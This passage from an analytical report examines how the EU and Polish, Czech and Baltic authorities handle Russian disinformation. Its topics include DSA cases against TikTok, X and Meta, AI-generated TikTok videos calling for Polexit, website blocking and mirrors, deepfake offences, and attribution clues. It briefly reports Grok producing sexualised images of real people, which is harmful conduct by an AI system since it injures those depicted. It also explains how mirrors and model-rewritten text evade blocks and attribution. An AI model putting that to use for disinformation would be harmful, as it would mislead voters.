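NASK's centre found 11 similar accounts. TikTok blocked the six on its platform, but four on X and one on Facebook stayed up. TikTok's stricter moderation, visible throughout NASK's 2025 figures, is a likelier reason for the difference than the act alone or the threat of punishment. All three companies have the same duties under Articles 34 and 35, and X left its four accounts up even though the Commission had fined it a week before the account changed its name.

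In early January the Commission asked the Polish ministry for material on the videos. According to the Polish news agency PAP (2026), Standerski called this part of the preparations for proceedings. heise online's *AI disinformation on TikTok* opens by reporting that the Commission had launched an investigation, but the spokesperson it cites said only that the Commission was in close contact with Warsaw, gathering details and assessing whether TikTok had met its obligations.

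The Commission gave its fullest answer on 23 February 2026, in a written reply to Krzysztof Brejza, a Polish member of the European Parliament. *EU targets TikTok over pro-Polexit campaign in Poland* (Bonini, 2026) quotes Virkkunen as writing that the Commission had "engaged in exchanges with the provider of TikTok and third parties" about the account or accounts. She added that the existing investigations of TikTok were continuing. There is no public sign that the Commission has since opened a separate case on the Polish videos or ordered interim measures.

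No one appears to have publicly identified the account's operator. The government spokesman, Adam Szłapka, said there was no doubt that the videos were Russian disinformation and cited Russian syntax in the scripts. Standerski's letter described signs of a coordinated campaign but did not mention Russia. Wójtowicz said at the time that it was unclear who was behind the videos. She thought they might have been a test of how people and platforms would react, or the start of a larger campaign that someone noticed too early.

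TikTok holds the evidence most likely to settle the matter, such as the account's login records and any sign that it changed hands in December. The Commission may have asked the company for that evidence, but neither has published anything about it. The act does not require the Commission to identify the account's operator, because its case would be against the platform.

### The cases to December 2026

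When the Polish videos reached the Commission, it already had several cases open against the largest platforms. These are the cases most closely related to elections and manipulation, with TikTok's other cases for comparison.

| Platform | Subject | Opened | What has happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | Checkmarks, advertising records, researchers' access to data | December 2023 | €120 million fine in December 2025, which X is challenging in court |
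| X | Illegal content, information manipulation, recommendation system | December 2023 | The Commission widened the case in January 2026 |
| TikTok | Advertising records | February 2024 | Binding commitments in December 2025 |
| TikTok | Addictive design, minors' accounts, harmful recommendations | February 2024 | Preliminary findings in February, July and November 2026 |
| Meta | Deceptive advertising, disinformation and political content | April 2024 | Open when Poland pressed for a fine in August 2026 |
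| TikTok | Risks to elections | December 2024 | The Commission was still gathering evidence in October 2026 |

The Commission fined X on 5 December 2025, almost two years after opening the case. It was the first fine under the act. *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision* (Pingen, 2026) describes three breaches. Anyone could buy X's blue checkmark without a meaningful identity check, so it misled users about who was authentic. X's public record of adverts was unreliable and left out important details, such as who had paid. X also obstructed researchers, partly by forbidding them to collect public posts automatically. The fine did not concern disinformation or anything that X's users had posted.

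Still, these breaches affect the work of the region's institutions. An impersonator gains credibility from a checkmark, and analysts looking for a covert advertiser need to know who paid. X had 60 working days to say how it would fix the checkmarks and 90 to produce a plan for the other two problems. Agence Europe's *X challenges €120 million fine imposed on it under DSA* reports that X, its sister company xAI and their owner, Elon Musk, each appealed against the decision on 16 February 2026. These appeals are the first court challenge to a fine under the act, and the judges' view of how the Commission calculated the fine will affect later cases.

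The part of the X case that deals with information manipulation is still open. In January 2026 the Commission extended it to cover more of X's recommendation system. The Commission also opened a new investigation into Grok, X's built-in chatbot, after Grok produced sexualised images of real people (European Commission, *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026).

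TikTok avoided a fine over its advertising records by offering commitments, which the Commission accepted the day it fined X. TikTok must now show each advert in full, including links, and update the record within 24 hours. Google's advertising library updates more slowly, so NASK's analysts can miss two-day campaigns. Once TikTok meets its commitment, analysts should be able to find such campaigns there while they are still running. The agreed deadlines ran for up to 12 months, so the last falls about now.

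The Commission's findings against TikTok in 2026 have all concerned users' welfare. In February it objected to features such as endless scrolling, and TikTok called its account of the platform "categorically false" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*). In July it objected to the privacy settings on minors' accounts. In November it found that the "For You" feed could trap people in a run of videos about sadness or body image, and that TikTok had not done enough to assess or reduce this risk (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach*).

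The November finding matters most for elections, although it doesn't cover them, because it applies Articles 34 and 35 to the system that also recommended Georgescu's videos. If the Commission can defend the finding, it will have a tested method for the Romanian case, where the evidence is harder to interpret. The campaign group Global Witness found in an experiment that TikTok's feed strongly favoured Georgescu over his rival, but Albert notes that ordinary users' behaviour might account for some of the gap.

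In August 2026 Poland's digital affairs minister, Krzysztof Gawkowski, asked the Commission to broaden its assessment of Meta and fine the company €250 million in a dispute over false advertising. Rafał Skibicki, a lawyer interviewed in Rzeczpospolita's *Ekspert* (2026), considered the request largely political. He said it does not bind the Commission but may give it new evidence. By mid-September the first member states had responded to Poland's call for support, according to Spider's Web's *Polska zbiera Europę przeciwko Mecie. Pierwsze kraje już dołączyły* (2026).

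### Poland and Czechia without fully empowered coordinators

The DSA applies directly in every member state, so TikTok and X have the same duties to users in Poland as to users elsewhere in the EU. But national law must give an authority the power to enforce the act at home. In May 2025 the Commission took Poland and Czechia, along with Cyprus, Portugal and Spain, to court for failing to do this.

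Poland's parliament passed a bill to enforce the Digital Services Act, which named the responsible authorities and set out penalties, a complaints procedure and rules for appointing trusted flaggers. President Karol Nawrocki vetoed the bill on 9 January 2026, calling it "administrative censorship".

He objected to the part that let officials order illegal content blocked. According to Polskie Radio, he criticised the 14-day period for appealing their decisions as a poor substitute for real judicial oversight. Dorota Głowacka of the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group, told Seavon that such fears had been justified for an early draft but not for the final text. The final text limited blocking to 27 serious offences and gave the author of a post the right to take part in the proceedings. An appeal to a court would have kept the post online until a judge ruled.

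The veto means that the work has to start again, as EDRi's *President's veto further delays the implementation of the DSA in Poland* (2026) explains. The ministry began consultations on a new draft three days later. In the meantime several things are missing:

- No Polish authority can certify trusted flaggers, so no Polish organisation, including NASK's centre, can obtain that status at home.
- Users have no proper national procedure for complaints under the act.
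- Platforms based in Poland face no national penalties for breaking it.

Gawkowski called the veto a "veto to online security", but it probably hampers work against foreign influence campaigns less than that suggests. Trusted flaggers get priority only for notices about illegal content, and most of the false claims that NASK reports are legal. Calling for Poland to leave the EU is also legal, so the blocking power that provoked the veto almost certainly could not have been used against Prawilne Polki. Poles can also take disputes with platforms to Appeals Centre Europe, because it holds an Irish certificate.

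A stronger coordinator would help most in dealing with the Commission. The act lets coordinators formally ask the Commission to assess whether a VLOP has broken the rules. Standerski instead wrote to the Commission as a minister and sent a copy to the president of UKE. A regulator with investigators and a settled mandate could have sent a documented case, with evidence from earlier complaints. Regnier's comments on Romania suggest that checking the evidence delays the Commission.

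Czechia, by contrast, has a coordinator, ČTÚ, but had not given it the necessary powers or set penalties when the Commission went to court. Polskie Radio (2026) still listed Czechia among the non-compliant states in January. A coordinator without those powers can attend meetings and pass on information, but it cannot investigate and punish a platform based in Czechia. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania have coordinators in place.

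### The disinformation code and AI labels

Two other sets of rules might have applied to Prawilne Polki. The first is the EU's disinformation code, a voluntary agreement in which platforms promise, for example, to cut off advertising revenue for disinformation, work with fact-checkers and act against fake accounts. Since 1 July 2025 it has been a code of conduct under the DSA. Signing it counts in a platform's favour when the Commission judges the platform's precautions, and independent auditors check whether the platform keeps its promises. But a company can leave, as X did in 2023, and signatories can choose which commitments to accept.

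The code has mainly produced information. In 2025, TikTok's report under the code listed six covert networks aimed at Romanians that the company had removed in 2024. Romania Insider describes another network, of 27,217 accounts, that used a seller of fake engagement and posted comments in bulk to promote Georgescu and the nationalist party AUR. Outsiders would have struggled to compile such figures, but the figures are TikTok's own account of its successes and do not show how many networks it missed.

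Article 50 of the EU's AI Act also requires labelling. Companies that provide AI generators must mark the output in a form that software can detect. Organisations and professionals who publish a deepfake must disclose that it is artificial. They must also disclose AI-written text on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. Under the act as adopted in 2024, these duties start to apply on 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed giving generators already on the market longer to comply with part of them.

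Prawilne Polki exposes a gap in the disclosure rule. The AI Act defines a deepfake as content that resembles existing people, objects, places or events and would falsely appear authentic. The women in the videos did not exist, so it is doubtful that the definition covers them. The duty to add a machine-readable mark does cover invented people, but an operator can use a generator whose maker ignores EU law, and a mark may not survive editing and uploading.

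Neither duty falls on TikTok as the host of the videos. It has to deal with unlabelled AI material because of its own rules, which the Polish ministry said the videos broke, and because labelling is one of the measures listed in Article 35. The marks required by the AI Act could still help TikTok recognise some videos automatically, though the people most likely to leave them intact are careless operators and those who did not mean to deceive anyone.

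### Is it too slow for a two-week campaign?

Defenders of the DSA can point to changes that affect much more than a single account. The fine on X and TikTok's commitments both concern outsiders' ability to see what happens on a platform. ISD, DFRLab and the fact-checkers in Riga and Warsaw all work with evidence from platforms. Better advertising records would help them investigate any later campaign, whether or not a language model wrote it.

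The Romanian case also seems to have changed TikTok's conduct before any ruling. The company improved its detection and labelling of political accounts and announced a team of 120 experts for the repeat election. The act also protects speech. According to Virkkunen (2026), appeals under it have led platforms to restore millions of posts they had wrongly removed.

The independent audits are a weaker part of the defence. TikTok called election misinformation a "Tier 1" priority in its risk assessment for 2023, but the accounting firm KPMG gave no opinion when it audited the next assessment. KPMG said it could not finish without knowing the criteria behind the Commission's open proceedings against TikTok. An auditor that gives no opinion when the Commission suspects a breach is little help in establishing whether there was one.

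Critics have the stronger argument where time matters. Jan Penfrat of EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, asked Seavon whether regulators could act fast enough to improve matters now, "not in a year or two". Volunteers, journalists and ordinary users dealt with Prawilne Polki without regulators, and TikTok deleted it about two and a half weeks after it took that name. The Commission's written answer came ten weeks after the renaming, and the Romanian case has gone on for nearly two years without a published finding.

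Removing the account did not end the campaign for Polexit on TikTok either, since live streams still called for it that winter. Wójtowicz describes a "Hydra effect", in which new profiles appear after others disappear. A ruling that made TikTok better at detecting such profiles would be worth waiting for, even if it came too late to help detect the first one.

Since November 2025, the Commission has been preparing a protocol for coordinating the response to major incidents of information manipulation. The protocol could speed up contact between Brussels, national authorities and platforms, but the activity of a small TikTok account may never count as a major incident.

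Interim measures are the one binding tool that could work within weeks. The Commission already had proceedings open on TikTok's election risks when Standerski asked for such measures, so it may not have needed a new case. But he wanted an order to limit AI-generated videos that called for leaving the EU. Polls that month showed about 25% support for leaving. The order would have restricted one side of a lawful debate but not AI-generated videos for the other side.

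An order based on behaviour would avoid that problem. The Commission could require that when an established account changes its name, language and subject at the same time, TikTok review it before recommending its new videos to strangers. Some of those accounts would belong to people who had taken up a new hobby, and a moderator could clear them. Prawilne Polki would have come up for review on 13 December, the day it posted its first two videos.

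## Do website blocking, sanctions and criminal law still work?

Regulators in Latvia and Lithuania can make every internet provider in the country block a website within days, while the European Commission can take years to rule against a platform. But a blocked site stays online, and Russian outlets have been finding ways around national blocks since 2022.

### How a national block works

When someone types in a web address, the browser looks up the site's numerical IP address on a domain name (DNS) server, usually one run by the internet provider. Under DNS blocking, that server does not return the address or sends the visitor to a warning page. Users can get round this by switching to another company's DNS server or using a virtual private network. Providers can also block the IP address itself, which is harder to evade but also blocks any unrelated sites that share it.

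Lithuania's media regulator, LRTK, needed a court's permission before it could block 23 websites that offered television channels without the notification that the law requires (LRTK, 2026). Most of the sites carried channels that Lithuania had suspended for war propaganda or under EU sanctions. The Regional Administrative Court gave permission on 13 January 2026, and LRTK then ordered internet providers to block the sites through DNS within five days. Anyone who tries to open them now lands on an LRTK page about the restriction.

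Latvia's regulator, NEPLP, decides itself which websites to block. According to the Kyiv Independent, it finds sites through residents' complaints, reports from government bodies and its own monitoring. The State Security Service (VDD) sometimes supplies the assessment.

Latvia has a separate procedure for websites that retransmit television without authorisation. Bondarev (2026), in *Amendment to the Electronic Mass Media Law*, explains that NEPLP can block such a site for up to 24 months, during which the owner may apply for authorisation. It can also block a mirror, a substantially identical copy of the site at another address. Until June 2026 NEPLP had to wait for a block to expire before renewing it, which could leave a gap. It can now renew early if the programme comes from a state that threatens another state's sovereignty or territory.

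Estonia's regulator, TTJA, issued one of its first orders in March 2022, against seven Russian sites including those of the news agency TASS and the television channel NTV. It found that they spread war propaganda, justified a crime of aggression and incited hatred. The order was valid for 12 months, according to The Baltic Times' *Estonia restricts access to 7 hate-mongering websites* (2022).

### How many sites, and how many readers?

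Latvia began by blocking 71 websites on 15 March 2022 (European Audiovisual Observatory). By August 2025 the total had reached 413 (European Pravda, *Latvia blocks ten more websites spreading Russian propaganda*, 2025). NEPLP blocked 169 sites in the first year, 137 in 2023 and 88 in the first seven months of 2025. It added at least 21 more by September 2026, when it blocked the site of Belarusian state radio (nra.lv, *Liegta piekļuve radio tīmekļa vietnei propagandas dēļ*, 2026).

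Lithuania's regulator, LRTK, has ordered blocks on 282 websites in 52 decisions since 2018, according to its *Internet service providers required to block access to platforms distributing sanctioned content* (2026). The total includes unlicensed television services as well as propaganda. Estonia's TTJA had blocked 51 television channels and 273 websites, according to an undated statement by Tiit Riisalo, then a government minister, published by Via Baltica.

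The Czech telecommunications office (CTU) runs a much longer list, *Blocked websites*, which had 4,062 entries on 29 August 2026. It combines data from several authorities, and many entries are the finance ministry's listings of unlicensed gambling sites. Czechia can therefore block sites at scale, but it has not used this ability against propaganda as the Baltic states have. Poland does not seem to publish a total, and its president vetoed the bill that would have let officials order illegal content blocked.

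The best evidence on readers comes from NEPLP, which estimates that 40,000 to 68,000 people a month, roughly 2% to 4% of Latvia's population, would visit the blocked sites if they were open. It also counts up to half a million attempted visits a month, though these may include automated traffic and repeated attempts by the same people. NEPLP orders the blocks itself, so its estimate is not independent. Neither figure is a comparison of readership before and after a block, and no Baltic regulator seems to publish one.

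Blocking can fail badly when people really want the blocked content. Lithuania's LRTK blocked the pirate film site Filmai, but the site remains among the country's 100 most visited, according to TorrentFreak's *Lithuania Pitches Pirate Site Blocking as Defense Against “Hybrid Warfare”*. Blocking probably works better on propaganda, because few people are likely to make as much effort to read a Russian regional news site as to watch free films. It should work best on readers who would have arrived through a search result or a shared link.

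Viewers loyal to Russian television are harder to stop. In May 2026 LRTK said that platforms it had already blocked were still reaching users through changed DNS settings and internet television services. It responded by ordering blocks on 27 IP addresses as well as 33 domains.

### EU sanctions and their mirrors

Since March 2022 EU sanctions have banned the distribution of the Russian state outlets RT and Sputnik throughout the EU. National authorities and internet providers enforce the ban unevenly. DFRLab's *Sanctioned Kremlin-affiliated content persists via Pravda Network* (2026) found that several European providers blocked rt.com but that swentr.site, a mirror RT registered on 6 March 2022, was still available across the EU. DFRLab notes that such mirrors share rt.com's IP addresses, so a provider that blocked those addresses as well as the domain name would have blocked the mirrors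 too.

Platforms' enforcement has been just as patchy. Science Feedback's *Sanctioned but Thriving* (2024) described sanctioned outlets and people still accessible in the EU on the services of Meta, Google, X, TikTok and Telegram, through accounts with more than 20 million followers in total. Requests from national regulators can help, as when Google removed 201 blocked sites from its search results at LRTK's request (Baltic News' *Google removes Russian channels at Lithuanian request*).

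Czech websites also republish the sanctioned outlets' articles. The Insider reports that the Czech investigative outlet Voxpot examined 360,000 items from 16 platforms over 25 years and found that about 10% were translations or rewrites of material from outlets such as Sputnik, RT and RIA Novosti. UNITED24 Media, which the Ukrainian government backs, gives a total of 20,975 propaganda pieces, or about 6%. The two outlets may be counting different things. Distributing such material can bring a fine of up to 50 million korunas or eight years in prison. Voxpot's government sources said the authorities knew about the violations but hesitated to act.

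### Sputnik's Czech successor

When Czechia blocked Sputnik's Czech site in March 2022, the outlet told its readers to follow a Telegram channel called neČT24. A .cz website, 42TČen, later joined it. Both call themselves Sputnik Czechia's successors. DFRLab's *How Sputnik Czechia’s successor adapted to circumvent sanctions* (2026) traces what happened to them.

The website was full of Kremlin material, and its registered owner was "Jiří Novák", a very common Czech name. Reporters from the newspaper Deník N went to his registered address and could not find him. In August 2023 CZ.NIC, which administers .cz domains, blocked the domain because the owner had supplied insufficient information, not because of its content.

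42TČen came back at a .com address registered in Serbia, with name servers in the United States and hosting in Bulgaria. No single country can easily shut it down, and CZ.NIC doesn't control .com domains. The Bulgarian host might be vulnerable to enforcement, since EU sanctions also apply to companies there. But a prosecutor would have to show that the site is acting for Sputnik, and the outlet has made that difficult.

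For most of 2023 the outlet published about 225 stories a month, many of them copied from Russian sources. The number began to fall in October and was below 30 by January 2024, when the outlet had switched to interviews with Czech and Slovak politicians and commentators. Of the 777 articles from January 2024 to February 2026 that DFRLab examined, only ten referred to Russian sources, nine of them in the first month. Daniel Sterzik, who chairs the pro-Russian Stačilo! party, gave 103 interviews. Twelve representatives of Freedom and Direct Democracy (SPD), a far-right party that joined the governing coalition in November 2025, appeared in 154 stories.

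Interviewing Czech politicians is legal. DFRLab suggests that the interviewees are mostly responsible for what they say, so the outlet can publish Kremlin arguments without citing Kremlin media. Enforcement may therefore have cut the outlet's output by almost nine-tenths while pushing it towards material that is harder to prosecute and more relevant to Czech readers. DFRLab can't confirm that this was the reason for the switch, and output started to fall two months after the domain went down.

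The Telegram channel still republishes photographs and videos from RT and RIA Novosti. It had more than 33,000 subscribers. In January 2026 it posted less than half as often as at its peak in 2022, but other channels forwarded its posts more. During 2025 at least 79 Facebook accounts copied its posts 1,734 times, and the copies drew 225,000 reactions, comments and shares. Most of the accounts seemed to belong to real people, and DFRLab found no coordinated inauthentic network, so Facebook has little to remove under its rules on fake accounts.

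### Why cheap generation favours the blocked party

Copying a website was already cheap, and RT's mirror needed no AI. Language models help the operator disguise the copy. NEPLP can quickly block a site that is substantially identical to one it has already blocked. But if a model rewrites every article and the operator changes the name and design, the regulator has to assess the new site from the beginning, which in Lithuania can mean another application to court. The regulator's work per site stays about the same, while the operator's costs fall towards the price of a domain name.

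LRTK has automated part of its work. TorrentFreak reports that once the regulator sends a blocking instruction, providers across Lithuania apply it within 20 minutes. That leaves little delay in blocking a site, but someone still has to find it and establish that it breaks the law.

The new site also has no readers. To attract them, it must appear in search results, advertise, or get people with followers to share its links, and a language model provides none of these. Domains are cheap, but a registry that checks owners' identities makes each one riskier to use. A hosting company needs premises, equipment and a bank account. LRTK fined one, Melbikomas, €10,000 for breaching EU sanctions by hosting more than 50 sports channels. CORRECTIV's *Inside Doppelganger* (2024) describes how Doppelganger, which bought adverts from Meta, also depended on companies inside the EU.

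Operators can quickly replace some sanctioned hosting providers. A foundation that investigates such hosting told VSquare that after US sanctions on providers like the Russian company Aéza, the infrastructure passes to new legal entities within days. Freezing money may hurt operators more. On 21 April 2026 the EU sanctioned two pro-Russian organisations, Euromore and Pravfond, freezing their assets in the EU and barring EU citizens and companies from funding them (The Disinformation Observer, 2026, *This Week In Disinformation 19*). Changing web addresses doesn't unfreeze a bank account, though Russia can still try to pay people through intermediaries.

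Real people are the hardest to replace. Sterzik's 103 interviews are valuable to 42TČen because he is a real person who leads a party. If he breaks no law, the state cannot stop the outlet from interviewing him.

### Deepfake and bot offences

Latvia has gone furthest in writing criminal law for AI. According to parliament's own account, Saeima (2024), it voted on 9 May that year to make it a crime to use deepfake technology to make or distribute intentionally false, discrediting information about a party or candidate during the campaign or on election day. The maximum penalty is five years in prison. The law took effect on 22 May, according to International IDEA's *Latvia* (2024), and parliament later added an offence covering deepfakes of candidates for posts that parliament fills.

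The definition is narrow. It would not cover the forged Euronews report of August 2026 about NATO soldiers shot in Latvia, because that report discredited no candidate. It would also exclude a video of an invented young woman urging people to vote for a party, and any deepfake from before the campaign period. Even when a video meets the definition, police have to find its maker, who may be in Russia.

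No prosecution under the offence seems to be public. The known election cases are more traditional. In February 2026 VDD (2026) asked prosecutors to charge a person accused of unlawfully influencing voters in the Cēsis municipality the previous summer, in a case about ballots. Shortly before the October 2026 parliamentary vote, the service had found no significant, systematic Russian effort to sway the result (Daily Baltic's *Latvian security service says election provocations remain possible* (2026)).

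Latvia's campaign law adds administrative rules, which KNAB, the anti-corruption bureau, enforces. Paid campaign material made with AI must carry a clear label, although AI-written text is exempt. Fines reach €700 for a person and €7,100 for an organisation. KNAB needs an expert opinion that AI was used before it can act, according to BB.LV's *Campaigning for the Saeima Elections Has Started* (2026). Such an opinion could be hard to obtain for a good fake because detection tools are unreliable.

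The same law bans campaigning through fake or anonymous accounts that automated systems create. KNAB or the injured party can ask the platform to stop the activity. If the platform refuses, KNAB can inform the consumer protection centre, which can refer the matter to the European Commission.

Estonia, Poland and Czechia do not appear to have a specific offence for election deepfakes. *Süvavõltsingute loomise ja levitamisega seonduvad ohud* (Kõiv 2025), a master's thesis at the University of Tartu, considers how existing Estonian law can deal with them. In Poland a candidate can ask a court to ban untrue campaign material, and the court has 24 hours to rule. This procedure works against a rival party with a known address, but hardly against an anonymous account.

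Prosecutors have made more use of older offences, which apply whatever tool the suspect used. Likumi.lv, which publishes Latvia's laws, gives the penalties.

| Latvian offence | Maximum prison term | Recent use |
|---|---|---|
| Publicly glorifying or justifying war crimes | 5 years, or 6 for a group, a public official or use of an automated data processing system | Telegram posts; VDD sought charges in February 2026 |
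| Inciting national or ethnic hatred | 3 years; 5 for a group, a public official or use of an automated data processing system; 10 with violence, threats or an organised group | The same Telegram case |
| Helping a foreign state act against Latvia | 5 years, or 20 for a group or public official | Case against an MP, opened in June 2025 |
| Violating sanctions | 4 years, or 8 in aggravated cases | |

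In August 2026 VDD also sought charges against a resident who used several TikTok accounts to promote the idea that Daugavpils, a largely Russian-speaking city, should leave Latvia (VDD, 2026). The account that first published the posts was removed at VDD's request.

Estonia has gone further against someone who worked for Russian state media. Freedom House's *Estonia* reports that in June 2025 a court sentenced the journalist Svetlana Burceva to six years for treason and breaching sanctions. Prosecutors said she had also worked with a Russian agent to produce propaganda. In Lithuania the regulator, RTCL, fined someone €3,100 for offering more than 1,040 channels online, some of them sanctioned Russian ones. Police could reach all these suspects, but they cannot reach the people who run Storm-1516 from Russia.

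### The free-expression objection

European courts accept restrictions on speech if they have a basis in law, pursue a legitimate aim such as national security, and are necessary in a democratic society, meaning that they answer a pressing need and go no further than they have to. In July 2022 the EU's General Court upheld the ban on RT against a challenge by its French branch. The court relied partly on the systematic nature of the propaganda during a war and on the ban being temporary and reversible, but the ban is still in force more than four years later.

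It is easiest to show that blocking is necessary for sites that serve the war directly. NEPLP member Ieva Kalderauska told Latvian radio that some of the blocked sites called on readers to join the Russian army. The case is weaker for some recent additions. In May 2026 NEPLP blocked two sites of Telesur, the Latin American broadcaster that Venezuela's government supports, for "one-sided and biased" coverage of the war (BB.LV's *Access to Two More Websites with Pro-Russian Content Closed in Latvia* (2026)), though plenty of lawful journalism is one-sided. In July it blocked three history sites partly because they romanticised the Soviet period (Gorod.lv's *NEPLP ограничил доступ к трем интернет-ресурсам* (2026)), which is far from urging readers to enlist.

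Defenders of the blocks reply that Latvia borders Russia, has a large Russian-speaking minority and treats its information space as part of national security. They argue that the combined effect of hundreds of sites matters more than what any one of them publishes. But this argument could justify blocking almost any site with a favourable view of Russia, and each restriction is supposed to be tested for proportionality. A regulator also has to show that a block achieves something. The half a million attempted visits suggest that Latvia's blocks do, although the case for blocking a site is weaker if it reappears under another name.

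Prosecuting politicians raises a more serious objection, because courts protect political debate more strongly than almost any other speech. VDD opened the case against Aleksejs Rosļikovs, a member of parliament, after assessing his remarks in a plenary sitting four days earlier and his other recent activities (VDD, 2025). Freedom House lowered one of Estonia's scores because of Burceva's long pretrial detention, though it still rates the country's internet freedom 91 out of 100.

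Technical errors can harm people who have nothing to do with Russia. In 2020 the European Court of Human Rights ruled against Russia in the case of Vladimir Kharitonov, who had lost his website because it shared an IP address with a blocked one. The ruling is relevant to Lithuania, where LRTK has blocked more than 7,000 IP addresses, mostly in its work against piracy. Dutch internet providers had a similar problem in December 2025, when they adopted a combined list of 797 domains from five countries and customers lost access to ShareChat, a large Indian social network, and the video site Odysee. Most of the unexpected blocks came from Lithuania's list, which is based on a broader national law as well as on EU sanctions. The providers dropped the Lithuanian entries, leaving 335 domains.

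There is less disagreement about political deepfakes. The *Report on freedom of expression* by the Venice Commission, the Council of Europe's constitutional advisory body, repeats a recommendation that states prohibit and punish deceptive AI content meant to influence an election. Latvia's requirement that the falsehood be intentional and discrediting protects most satire and honest mistakes, but also excludes much of what foreign operators make.

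Blocking powers can also spread to other purposes. In October 2026 Latvia's health ministry sent parliament a bill that would let the State Language Centre restrict websites to protect the Latvian language, according to Gorod.lv's *Центру госязыка Латвии планируют дать право блокировать интернет-ресурсы* (2026). The ministry had revised the bill after a parliamentary committee asked for a new assessment of whether such restrictions were proportionate.

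## Can security services still say who is behind a campaign?

Sanctions and criminal charges need a named culprit. The EU's diplomatic service could not name one for 65% of the incidents it recorded in 2025.

Analysts infer who is behind a campaign by asking how likely each clue would be if the Russian state were responsible, and how likely if it were a Belarusian agency, a spammer or a Polish activist. News reports often don't distinguish between finding that new posts belong to a known operation and finding that a particular government directs it. DFRLab tied the August 2026 hoaxes about the Baltic states to Storm-1516 through accounts it already knew and the group's habit of cloning news sites. It relied on earlier attributions for the link to Russian military intelligence. If those were wrong, or if someone else copied the habit, the new attribution would be wrong too.

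| Evidence | What it can show | What generative AI changes |
|---|---|---|
| Language | The language the author normally works in | Weakens it most, since a model avoids foreign slips and can also fake them |
| Content overlap | Which outlets copy from which | Rewriting defeats searches for identical text |
| Technical infrastructure | Links between sites, and sometimes the operator's computer settings | Little |
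| Posting behaviour | Working hours, automation, coordination | Software can vary the timing of each account |
| Money | Who pays whom | Payments still leave records, but a cheap campaign needs fewer of them |
| Human and signals intelligence | Orders, names, motives | Little, as long as people still give the orders |

Matching text proves that content was copied, but it doesn't prove that one outlet controls another. For the German Marshall Fund's *New Proxy, Same as the Old Proxy*, researchers ran more than 3,500 Polish-language articles from the Pravda network through a tool that finds identical or nearly identical text elsewhere. They concluded that Russia increasingly relies on outlets with which it often has no formal ties, and that it supports them more by amplifying them than by visibly funding them. *Lega Artis’ Rise to Prominence*, by Koronska, Benzoni and colleagues, describes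 a Polish site that began in 2018 as a legal advice blog and now translates and reposts sanctioned Russian material. Such a site may have no hidden sponsor.

### Polskanews.org

The most detailed public attribution of a site aimed at Poland is DFRLab's *Polskanews.org* (2026), a joint investigation with analysts at Erebus. The site opened in August 2020, days after protests broke out against Belarus's president, Alyaksandr Lukashenka, and it soon accused Poland of orchestrating them. It presented itself as an independent Polish outlet with a Polish staff. At least one contributor was invented, with a profile photograph taken from a real user of the Russian social network VK. The operators had flipped the photograph horizontally, which makes it harder to trace with a reverse-image search.

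Domain records and image metadata gave away almost nothing. Then the investigators found a file with a Russian name in the Internet Archive's list of the site's old addresses. They downloaded 3,278 archived pages and searched the code for Cyrillic characters, which turned up in 125 places. The best clues were mistakes that a reader would never see:

- In four articles from late 2020, the code gave Russian as the document's main language and marked the Polish text as the exception. A Polish writer's word processor would normally do the opposite.
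- In one article the author typed "ó" correctly 21 times but three times used the Cyrillic "у", which stands for the same sound. Translation software does not make that mistake, while someone used to a Russian keyboard might.
- One headline began with a Cyrillic "С", which looks identical to the Latin letter. The publishing software turned it into a visible code in the article's web address, and the address appeared on 23 archived pages.

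The investigators set aside Cyrillic with an innocent explanation, such as the name of the Ukrainian border guard in a source credit.

The site's behaviour also suggested an office further east. Until April 2023 most activity fell between 06:00 and 16:00 UTC, in both summer and winter. That meant a 9 a.m. start all year in Minsk and Moscow, which do not change their clocks. Staff in Warsaw could have kept the same hours, but only by starting at 7 a.m. in winter and 8 a.m. in summer. Two days before Poland's October 2023 election, the site published a claim that the ruling party was compiling a blacklist of demonstrators. No other Polish outlet ran the story, but two Belarusian Telegram channels did. Four days after the vote, the site stopped publishing original commentary.

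DFRLab concluded that this evidence was consistent with possible Belarusian state involvement, or with Russia and Belarus working together, and that a definitive attribution would need more intelligence. That caution seems right. A computer set to Russian suggests an author who works in Russian, but so do millions of people in Belarus and Ukraine. The articles defending Lukashenka and the help from Belarusian channels reduce the number of likely suspects but don't show who the author worked for.

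### What if the Polish had been flawless?

An operator who pasted in Polish text from a language model would not have typed a Cyrillic "у" for "ó". The Russian language tags would also have disappeared, unless the text passed through the same word processor before publication. A generated face could not have been traced to a VK user, but the contributor would still have had no career that anyone could look up.

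Among the clues that DFRLab rated most highly, the Russian file names and the Russian heading on the contact page would probably have survived. Better writing would not have removed them, because they came from handling files and building the website. The hosting company, known for resisting takedown requests, would still have looked odd, but other customers share the same server. Analysts could have said with some confidence that the site was not what it claimed to be and that someone who used Russian had worked on it. The case that Belarus was behind the site would have rested mainly on its timing, its opinions and the channels that spread its stories.

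Ordinary automation had already removed one kind of evidence. In spring 2023 the operators installed software that republished old articles about every four hours, day and night, so analysts could no longer learn anything about the staff from posting times. By January 2024, however, the software was saving empty image files, and its replacement left scraps of web code in file names. Such faults can help analysts connect sites that share the same tools.

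The clearest slips in typing and formatting date from the site's first few months and survive because the Internet Archive kept copies. Operations that started before good language models existed may still have early mistakes like these for investigators to find, but newer ones may not.

### "Russian syntax"

The Polish government offered much thinner evidence when it said there was "no doubt" that Russia was behind the Prawilne Polki videos. According to Notes from Poland, its spokesman pointed to Russian syntax in some of the spoken texts.

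Anyone can check the Cyrillic letters on the archived Polskanews pages, but the government does not seem to have published the sentences in which it found Russian syntax. Russian word order in a Polish script could come from a Russian, Ukrainian or Belarusian author, from machine translation, or from a video generator that handles Polish badly. Someone who wanted Russia to be blamed could also ask a model to produce it. The syntax is stronger evidence if AI videos made by Poles rarely contain the same constructions, but nobody seems to have checked how often they do. DFRLab found 125 traces of Cyrillic and still wrote "possible". The government may also have had secret evidence, but "no doubt" was far too strong for the evidence it made public.

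### Voice of Europe

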